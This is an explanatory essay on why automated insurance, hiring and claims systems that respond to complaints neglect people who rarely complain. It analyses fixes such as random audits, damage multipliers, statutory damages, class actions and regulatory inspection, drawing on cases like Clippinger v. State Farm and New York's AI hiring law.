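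That reduction is suspiciously large. Fewer than a third of the patients took part in the program, and the estimated drop among them accounts for only about 64 of the 92 visits. All but one of the researchers worked for the company that ran the program, and they didn't assign clinics at random. The study is better evidence that an organization can change its target in practice than of how much the change helps.

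Changing the objective would be harder for an insurer than for a hospital. Hospital records already list illnesses, but an insurer would need a random audit to find wrong denials that nobody appealed. The audit might not need a huge sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that picked the least biased of several health targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, though those targets already existed. The insurer would also lose money on every wrong denial it stopped making, whereas the hospital gave up little that its program was meant to achieve.

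### Counting every group's injuries equally

A company that has measured injuries must also decide how to weigh them. The company with 40 reviewers could minimize H₁ + H₂, the total injuries in its two groups, instead of claims. It would then split the reviewers equally. Injuries would fall from 47.1 to 27.1 a year and the gap between the groups would disappear, but expected claims would rise from 1.71 to 2.98.

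Preventing the 20 injuries means accepting 1.27 extra claims a year. If a claim costs the company $50,000, it pays about $3,200 for each injury prevented. That is far less than the patient would lose if the injury is the loss of a $16,000 nursing stay, but the savings go to the patients rather than the company.

Another option is to protect whichever group is worse off by minimizing the larger of H₁ and H₂. In the original example, this also produces an equal split. The results differ if reviewers are less effective for one group, perhaps because its files are less complete. For example, each reviewer might prevent a tenth of the remaining injuries in the high-claiming group but only a twentieth in the other.

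| Objective | Injuries, high-claiming group | Injuries, low-claiming group | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest injuries overall | 16.6 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Protect the worse-off group | 26.4 | 26.4 | 52.7 |

Protecting the worse-off group prevents about seven injuries in that group and causes about ten more in the other. Some people would accept that trade for fairness. It becomes hard to defend if reviewers can barely help the worse-off group, because the company would then assign nearly all its reviewers to that group and achieve little.

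Both objectives require a reliable count of injuries. The company could estimate injuries by dividing each group's claims by its claim rate, so that one claim from the low-claiming group would count as 50 injuries. With reviewers split equally, that group has 13.5 injuries a year but would file no claims in about three years out of four, so the estimate would usually be zero and occasionally 50. Random audits would give a much steadier estimate.

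The company could also choose the wrong thing to equalize. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives similar decision rates across groups as one example of fairness. But if one group is sicker, enrolling equal shares of both groups in a care program would leave more of the sicker group's patients without the care they need. The company avoids this problem if it compares the groups' injuries instead.

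### Hiding signs of recourse

A company could also keep its software from identifying likely complainers by removing lawyers' letters, advocates' names and past complaints from each file. Removing details that help predict who will complain, but not whether a decision is right, makes the software no worse at preventing harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients the health algorithm selects when its target is flawed.

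Hiding information has limits, since the same algorithm was racially biased even though race was left out. Other details can also reveal what the company removed. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) estimated people's race from other information in home loan and voter data, and their estimates improved when they added contextual details. Such estimates are often biased, especially for minorities.

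Even so, several weak clues can together predict fairly well who will complain. Suppose a person's language, address, writing style and six other details each correctly predict whether that person will complain 65% of the time. If the clues are independent, the majority of the nine is right 83% of the time. In the earlier example, labels that were right 80% of the time were enough to leave the low-claiming group with 65% of all injuries. Real clues overlap, so nine would reveal less than this, but a long file contains far more than nine.

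A company can check whether it has effectively hidden people's past complaints from its claims software by training a separate model to predict, from what remains in the file, who has complained before. If the predictions are accurate, the claims software could learn to make them too.

Removing more details eventually does harm. An insurer needs a patient's address to tell whether a nursing home is within reach, and their language to write a letter they can read. A lawyer might also point out in a letter that the insurer overlooked an x-ray. Someone could copy such facts into a standard form, but in Priest's experiment with rewriting complaints, the rewriting sometimes changed the facts.

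Hiding information can also make discrimination harder to detect. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* argues that auditing hiring outcomes requires job applicants to disclose private information and agree to let it be kept. A company can deal with this by storing the information where its auditors can access it but its software can't. Hiding information stops the software from sorting people, but it doesn't give the company any more reason to spend money on preventing injuries that few people will claim for.

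### Using complaints only for repairs

A company can stop rewarding its software for low complaint numbers and still act on complaints. If a patient reports that the software overlooked a surgeon's note, an engineer can find the fault, fix it, and search old files for other people it affected.

But complaints help reveal errors, especially rare ones, and software that doesn't train on them loses that information. Suppose a fault wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, and the company handles 100,000 requests a year. A random audit of 250 requests has only a 22% chance of including any of the 100 mistakes. If 5% of the affected patients complain, the company can expect five complaints.

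The company can recover much of this information by training on an estimate that combines complaints with a random audit of everyone else:

estimated wrong refusals = wrong refusals among complaints + (share wrong in the audited sample × number of refusals without a complaint)

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals lead to complaints, and reviewers find that 80 of those 100 were wrong. They also audit 90 of the 900 refusals that nobody complained about and find nine mistakes, which suggests about 90 mistakes among all 900. Together, that makes an estimated 170 wrong refusals, more than twice the number found through complaints alone. This method still counts every justified complaint, without treating a refusal as correct just because nobody complained.

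Even if complaints only guide repairs, engineers will hear mostly about faults that affect people who complain, and may fix those first. Engineers should instead rank repairs by the estimated number of people harmed. Managers can also undo the change by tying bonuses to complaint numbers, which would give employees the incentive that the company removed from the software.

### The danger of looking

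All of these changes except hiding signs of recourse require a company to look for harm that nobody has claimed for. The 90 or so patients in the last example had cost the company nothing. Once the company identifies them, it has a list of people who could sue and evidence that it wronged them, so a company trying to minimize liability may prefer not to look.

Companies faced the same dilemma over pollution. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the brewer Coors reviewed its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

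They use a model to explain why ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little. Suppose a problem does $1 million of harm, and the company could find it for $100,000 and fix it for another $400,000. A regulator has an 80% chance of discovering the problem if the company investigates, because the investigation leaves records, but only a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the fine is $1.25 million, a company that finds the problem and leaves it alone expects to pay $1 million, so it has good reason to spend the $400,000 to fix it. But finding and fixing the problem costs $500,000 in total, while never looking costs an expected $250,000, so the company doesn't look.

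Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining companies more if they didn't investigate. A $5 million fine would raise the expected cost of not investigating to $1 million, so the company would investigate and fix the problem. But a regulator may not know whether the company had investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on signs such as whether it disclosed the problem or tried to correct it.

Lawmakers have more often tried to make it legally safer for companies to look for their own violations. An audit privilege keeps a company's self-audit out of court. A safe harbor reduces or cancels penalties for companies that meet certain conditions. Under its 1995 policy, the EPA waived the punitive part of a fine if a company found a violation through systematic audits, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. Some states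 went further and offered complete immunity from penalties.

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared toxic emissions across US states and industries from 1989 to 2003. Privilege laws were associated with emissions 8% to 16% lower, and complete immunity with emissions 4.5% to 12% higher. They think privilege encouraged companies to find and fix problems, while immunity gave them less reason to prevent problems. But 20 of the 22 states with immunity also had privilege, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Adding the estimates together suggests emissions fell by only about 4% in states with both. The companies also reported the emissions figures themselves.

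Legal scholars have proposed similar protection for audits of discrimination. *Unconscious Bias and Self-Critical Analysis* (Pollard, 1999) argues for a limited privilege covering employers' reviews of their own bias. Companies can already get some protection for AI audits by putting lawyers in charge. An article in the National Law Review advises them to start every significant audit this way, so that legal privilege covers the analysis, and to prepare any disclosures for regulators separately.

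The main objection to privilege is that it hides evidence from the people who most need it. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that discrimination by software should be easier to prove than discrimination by managers, because an expert can rerun the program on altered files. In their view, plaintiffs lose out mainly because they can't get the data. If a company's audit is the only measurement of unclaimed harm, privilege could leave victims with no evidence.

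A compromise would protect the company's analysis but let plaintiffs or regulators test the software themselves. Privilege would then hinder plaintiffs less than it does in pollution cases, where nobody can rerun last year's emissions. That still wouldn't help patients who don't know they have a case. State environmental laws typically withdraw the privilege if a company doesn't correct what it finds, and a law for AI could similarly require insurers to reopen wrong denials. But if the 90 patients had each lost a $16,000 nursing stay, reopening their cases could cost the insurer about $1.4 million, which would give it a new reason not to look for wrong denials.

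## Which legal changes make unclaimed harm costly?

If unclaimed injuries cost a company nothing, it can abandon any of these technical changes as soon as they become expensive. Courts and lawmakers can change the cost itself. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if injurers sometimes escape paying, courts should make up for it by charging more when they don't escape:

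damages = harm / chance that the injurer has to pay

If every claim against the company with 40 reviewers succeeded, a court would multiply damages by 5 in the group where one injury in five leads to a claim, and by 50 in the group where one in 50 does. An injury in either group would then cost the company, on average, the full amount of the harm, and the company would minimize its liability by splitting the reviewers equally between the groups.

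The same calculation applies to the $16,000 nursing stay, where insurers reverse about 17% of denials on appeal. If wrong denials are reversed at the same rate, an insurer that loses an appeal should pay about $93,600, the price of the stay plus a $77,600 penalty. With a smaller penalty, wrong denials would still save the insurer money.

### Why courts can't simply multiply by 50

The multiplier has to differ between the groups. If a court multiplied everyone's damages by 10, an injury in the high-claiming group would still cost the company ten times as much as one in the low-claiming group, and the company would divide its 40 reviewers as before. It might hire more reviewers, but the low-claiming group would still have ten times as many injuries.

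Courts therefore need an estimate of each group's claim rate, which usually requires an audit or a list of victims, but the estimate can be rough. Suppose the low-claiming group's true rate is 2%, but a court estimates it at 4% and so multiplies the group's damages by 25. The company would assign about 23.5 reviewers to the high-claiming group and 16.5 to the low-claiming group. Total injuries would be 6% higher than with an equal split, compared with 74% higher without any multiplier.

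A court would find it much harder to justify paying one patient ten times as much as another for the same injury because the second belongs to a group that sues more. It could avoid this by basing the multiplier on the type of harm. In Raval's fraud cases, people who lost little rarely complained. If every complaint led to payment, the multiplier would be about 2,900 for one small fraud and 7 for a large one. Such multipliers would deter small frauds much better, but they wouldn't correct for differences in claim rates between groups that suffer the same kind of loss.

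American constitutional law also limits multipliers. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Multiplying damages by 50 means a punitive award of 49 times the compensation. The Court had suggested in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. Punitive damages also usually require worse conduct than ordinary carelessness.

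Some companies couldn't pay the multiplied damages. If a $20,000 injury leads to a $1 million award, a company with only $250,000 in assets will act as if the multiplier were 12.5 instead of 50. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, raise this problem about start-ups that sell AI legal advice to thousands of people and could never cover the damage from a systematic error. They propose liability insurance, with premiums that depend on how well the service performs. This works only if the insurer measures mistakes directly. If it sets premiums by counting claims, mistakes that hurt customers who don't file claims will again cost the start-up nothing.

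A multiplier can also make the company pay too much. Large awards attract lawyers, so multiplying damages by 50 might raise the claim rate from 2% to 10%, and the company would then pay an average of five times the harm from each injury. Members of the low-claiming group would become the most expensive people to serve, and the company might refuse them, as in the earlier examples of exclusion. Courts would have to lower the multiplier as claims rose.

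### Fixed sums and automatic payments

Fixed statutory damages are simpler because the legislature sets the amount in advance. The Illinois law on biometric data sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and victims don't have to prove a financial loss. A surgeon and a cleaner are entitled to the same amount for the same violation, whereas damages based on lost earnings would give the surgeon more.

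Fixed sums also make small cases worth a lawyer's time. A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn $267 from a wrongly denied $800 scan, but $1,667 if the law guaranteed the patient $5,000. That should raise claim rates most among people who can't pay a lawyer by the hour, but it doesn't help people who don't know they were harmed.

The Illinois law also shows how fixed damages can become excessive. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could violate the law each time an employee scanned a fingerprint, and the company estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that a person can generally recover only one payment for repeated scans.

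Automatic compensation removes the need to claim. British broadband companies in a scheme set up by the regulator Ofcom credit customers for late repairs and missed appointments, whether or not the customers complain. This works because the company's records show when the engineer arrived. Whether a medical denial was wrong is a matter of judgment, so an insurer would first have to admit the mistake. Lawmakers could still require automatic payment after someone finds a fault. If one patient's appeal exposed a software error that affected 100 people, the insurer would have to pay $1.6 million for all 100 nursing stays instead of paying for one. That would give it more reason to prevent such errors, but also to fight the appeal that could expose one.

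### The owners of 90,000 wrecked cars

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone a company treated in the same way, including people who never noticed the harm. If the class wins and the company pays class members directly, the money also reaches people who would never have filed a claim. Automated decisions seem well suited to class actions because software often applies the same formula to everybody.

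A federal appeals court has now made such cases harder to bring. The Sixth Circuit's *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026) concerns State Farm's promise to pay the "actual cash value" of destroyed cars in Tennessee. State Farm relied on an outside company's database, which took advertised prices for similar cars and reduced them on the theory that buyers usually negotiate a discount. For Jessica Clippinger's 2017 minivan, the advertised prices ran from $15,800 to $18,803, and the deductions from $790 to $940. After further adjustments, State Farm paid $14,490. Clippinger accepted the money but later sued, arguing that online price comparison had left dealers little room to negotiate and that the data behind the deduction were biased.

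A trial judge let Clippinger represent the owners of 90,000 vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the appeals court reversed that decision by 10 votes to 7. Judge Murphy wrote for the majority that State Farm had promised to pay what each car was worth, not to use a particular formula. An unjustified deduction therefore didn't prove that an owner had received too little, and State Farm had a right to present separate evidence about every car. He wrote that refunding the deduction to everyone would be a "Trial by Formula", which the Supreme Court had rejected. The majority added that a formula could hurt owners too. When three appraisers examined Clippinger's minivan during the lawsuit, two agreed on $18,476, and State Farm raised her payment by over $4,000. Refunding the deduction would have given her less than a quarter of that increase. Five other federal appeals courts had already rejected similar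 class actions.

Judge Gibbons, writing for the dissenters, replied that Clippinger accepted every step of State Farm's calculation except one. Gibbons argued that if that step was improper, it had lowered every payment, and a court could work out the individual amounts later. Gibbons also noted that State Farm had conceded that, on its reading of the law, an insurer might avoid a class action even if it chose values by throwing darts. An Arkansas jury had already found for a class of owners over the same deduction, and a judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in March 2026.

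The majority is right that two minivans of the same age can be worth different amounts, but the remedy it leaves is poor for most owners. Someone who disputes State Farm's offer must pay for their own appraiser and half the cost of a third, perhaps to recover about $850. If the deduction was unjustified and averaged that much, the 90,000 owners lost about $76 million. If 2% of them got the money back, State Farm would return about $1.5 million. Judge Bush, who joined the majority, would have gone further. In his view, an owner who accepted State Farm's offer had received the actual cash value as the policy defined it, so the company would win against any owner who hadn't disputed the offer.

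Lawmakers can address this without changing the rules for class actions. The majority distinguished a case from Washington State, where a regulation banned the negotiation deduction, so each owner's loss was the amount of the deduction. A rule that forbids a specific step in a calculation can therefore support a class action where a general promise of fair value can't.

The law firm Dechert notes that the reasoning may extend beyond insurance, to any class action in which people need individual proceedings to recover. Patients whom software wrongly refused care would have even more trouble suing as a class than car owners, because each patient's medical needs are different. The families suing UnitedHealth try to avoid this problem by arguing that every member overpaid for the promised review process. Their case is in Minnesota, where the Sixth Circuit's ruling isn't binding. The appeals court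 that covers both Minnesota and Arkansas declined in 2024 to review the Arkansas class before trial, but that doesn't mean it approved the class.

In the European Union, approved consumer organizations can bring representative actions, which are similar to class actions. Each country can decide whether consumers have to sign up first. If they do, the action leaves out people who never notice the harm.

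### Two complaints in two years

A regulator can protect people who never complain if it looks for violations itself. Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that screen applicants with automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but it investigated mainly when someone complained.

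The department had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and only two by the end of June 2025, according to an audit that the New York State Comptroller published that December. Rejected applicants usually don't know that software screened them, so they can't start a claim.

The auditors called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own and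 found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32.

All 32 of these companies had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply and were not a random sample. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites earlier research in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted audit reports. Of the posted reports, 96% showed impact ratios above 0.80, meaning the less favored group was selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most favored one. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish, and others may not have used a tool that the law covers. Outsiders cannot tell which. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) contrasts this with California, where data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) have to register with the state, so researchers know which companies to test.

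The department fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. The first reason is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations whether or not employers obey the law.

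Suppose 1,000 employers each commit one violation for a full year, and the maximum fine for each is $547,500. If one complaint a year leads to the maximum fine, each employer's expected cost is about $550. If inspectors instead visit 50 employers at random and recognize every violation, the expected cost is about $27,400. If they recognize only one violation in 17, as the department's review might suggest, it falls to about $1,600. Random inspection therefore also needs inspectors who can recognize violations.

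Random inspections also take up time on employers that obey the law, while a good complaint can lead inspectors to a serious case. But complaints are an unreliable guide to where the harm is. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes complaint counts in New York as a measure of people's capacity to complain, which rises with income, access to information in their language and trust in government. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) reports that, in Chinese data, inspectors could not verify about a quarter of environmental complaints, and the number of complaints varied with income and internet access. Regulators who choose their own targets can neglect people too. The same paper notes that a US clean-water program initially left out facilities in denser areas with more minority residents. A sensible compromise is to act on complaints but reserve a fixed share of inspections for random selection.

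New York's department may be changing. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. Sam Levine, its commissioner since the start of the year, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

### Will AI help more people complain?

AI could also raise claim rates without any new law, by making complaints cheaper. In an example from Amir and colleagues, an airline owes a passenger $50 for a canceled flight and won't pay. A lawyer would charge $500, so the airline can safely ignore the passenger. If an AI service can file the claim for $10, filing is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 20%. The airline also has to spend $10 on each case it defends, so it has more reason to settle. AI may help earlier too, since people can describe a bad experience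 to a chatbot and ask whether they have a legal claim.

For the company with 40 reviewers, the effect depends on who uses the new tools.

| Effect of AI on complaints | Claim rates (high / low) | Injuries, high-claiming group | Injuries, low-claiming group | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% / 2% | 4.3 | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| Doubles both groups' rates | 40% / 4% | 4.3 | 42.8 | 47.1 |
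| Adds 5 points in both groups | 25% / 7% | 7.2 | 25.6 | 32.7 |
| Adds 5 points in the high-claiming group only | 25% / 2% | 3.8 | 47.9 | 51.7 |

If mostly confident complainers adopt AI, the people who stay silent end up worse off than before. The early evidence on who uses it is mildly encouraging. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024, and that its use was slightly more common in areas with less education. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that complaints to the bureau probably written with AI were more likely to win relief. But people who use AI may differ from other complainers in ways that also help them win, and programs that detect AI writing make mistakes. Both studies covered only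 people who had complained, so neither can show whether AI persuaded anyone to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent.

Better-written complaints could still narrow the gap in payments that Haendler and Heimer found, since a chatbot can suggest asking for a refund and attaching documents. This advantage may shrink if every complaint looks equally polished.

More appeals alone would be a limited deterrent to wrong denials. If AI raised the appeal rate for the $16,000 nursing stay from 18% to 50%, and patients still won 95% of the time, a wrong denial would save the insurer $8,400 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. Even if every patient appealed, the insurer would lose only that handling cost, because a successful appeal only makes it pay what it already owed. Higher appeal rates would make penalties more practical, because the penalty needed to make wrong denials unprofitable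 falls from $77,600 at an 18% appeal rate to about $17,700 at 50%.

Institutions can also resist challenges. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organization using it. Organizations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to challenge them, hid how the system worked, or made small concessions and delayed. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the study doesn't show how common each response is. An insurer that receives ten times as many appeals could also use AI to reject them more cheaply.

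Users bear much of the risk when the AI gets the law wrong. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief with invented cases. A passenger with a 60% chance of winning $50 can expect to gain $20 after paying $10 for the AI service. Adding a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty would turn that into an expected loss of $80. Small claims and insurance appeals rarely carry that risk, so AI is likely to help most there.

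### American law in December 2026

The US government has been making some claims harder to bring. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money.

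The effect depends on who can sue. Since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, private individuals haven't been able to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so when the government stops enforcing the rule, the expected penalty for breaking it falls to nearly zero. In employment and housing, people can still sue on their own, but they lose the help of a government investigator, which matters most to those who can't afford a lawyer or a software expert.

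Some states have moved the other way. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for one, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions, which should help people notice a harm, but by June the state had postponed its detailed rules on how to give that notice. A Connecticut law will require employers to notify both applicants and employees from October 2027. Lawmakers dropped a provision that would have made employers state the main reasons for an unfavorable decision, so rejected applicants may learn that software was involved without learning why they were rejected.

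A notice requirement also helps less if nobody can enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) distinguishes a duty placed on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies in the same document that the document creates no enforceable right. In April 2025, the federal government stopped requiring its own agencies to give notice or let people opt out, though it kept the requirements for human oversight and appeals. People can therefore have a right to appeal a decision without knowing that AI was involved.

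Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the original took effect. When someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination law over a decision that software materially influenced, the new law divides fault between the software's developer and the company that used it, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). This could encourage claims against developers, who often know the most about a tool's flaws. It could also leave victims with less money. Suppose a rejected tenant wins $50,000, and the developer is 60% at fault and the landlord 40%. If each pays only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the tenant collects $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant could collect all $50,000 from the landlord.

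Nguyen and colleagues also gave 199 Americans invented cases of accidental harm involving AI and asked them to divide the blame. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. When the researchers explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, participants often moved that blame to the victim or the person using the AI, rather than to the company that deployed it. The shift appeared in 27% to 73% of these responses, depending on how the researchers measured it. Blaming the victim reduces the award in most states and can eliminate it in the few with contributory negligence. The researchers suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that a victim can still collect from whichever defendant has money.

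Americans injured by AI can also sue under ordinary injury law. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if the courts consider the technology socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Victims would then have to prove that a developer was careless, which is expensive. Yet a few successful suits can protect many other people. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits over drugs have exposed hidden risks and pushed manufacturers to keep testing.

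### What Europe adopted and what it dropped

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity would make either excessively difficult to prove. These rules should raise victims' chances of winning and persuade more lawyers to take their cases.

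The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can claim compensation under it, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software cannot.

The European Commission's AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those other cases. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and to show that a company's fault caused the harm, including in cases of discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People refused a job or a loan therefore still depend on national law and the EU's existing rules on discrimination and data protection. Those who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to use either.
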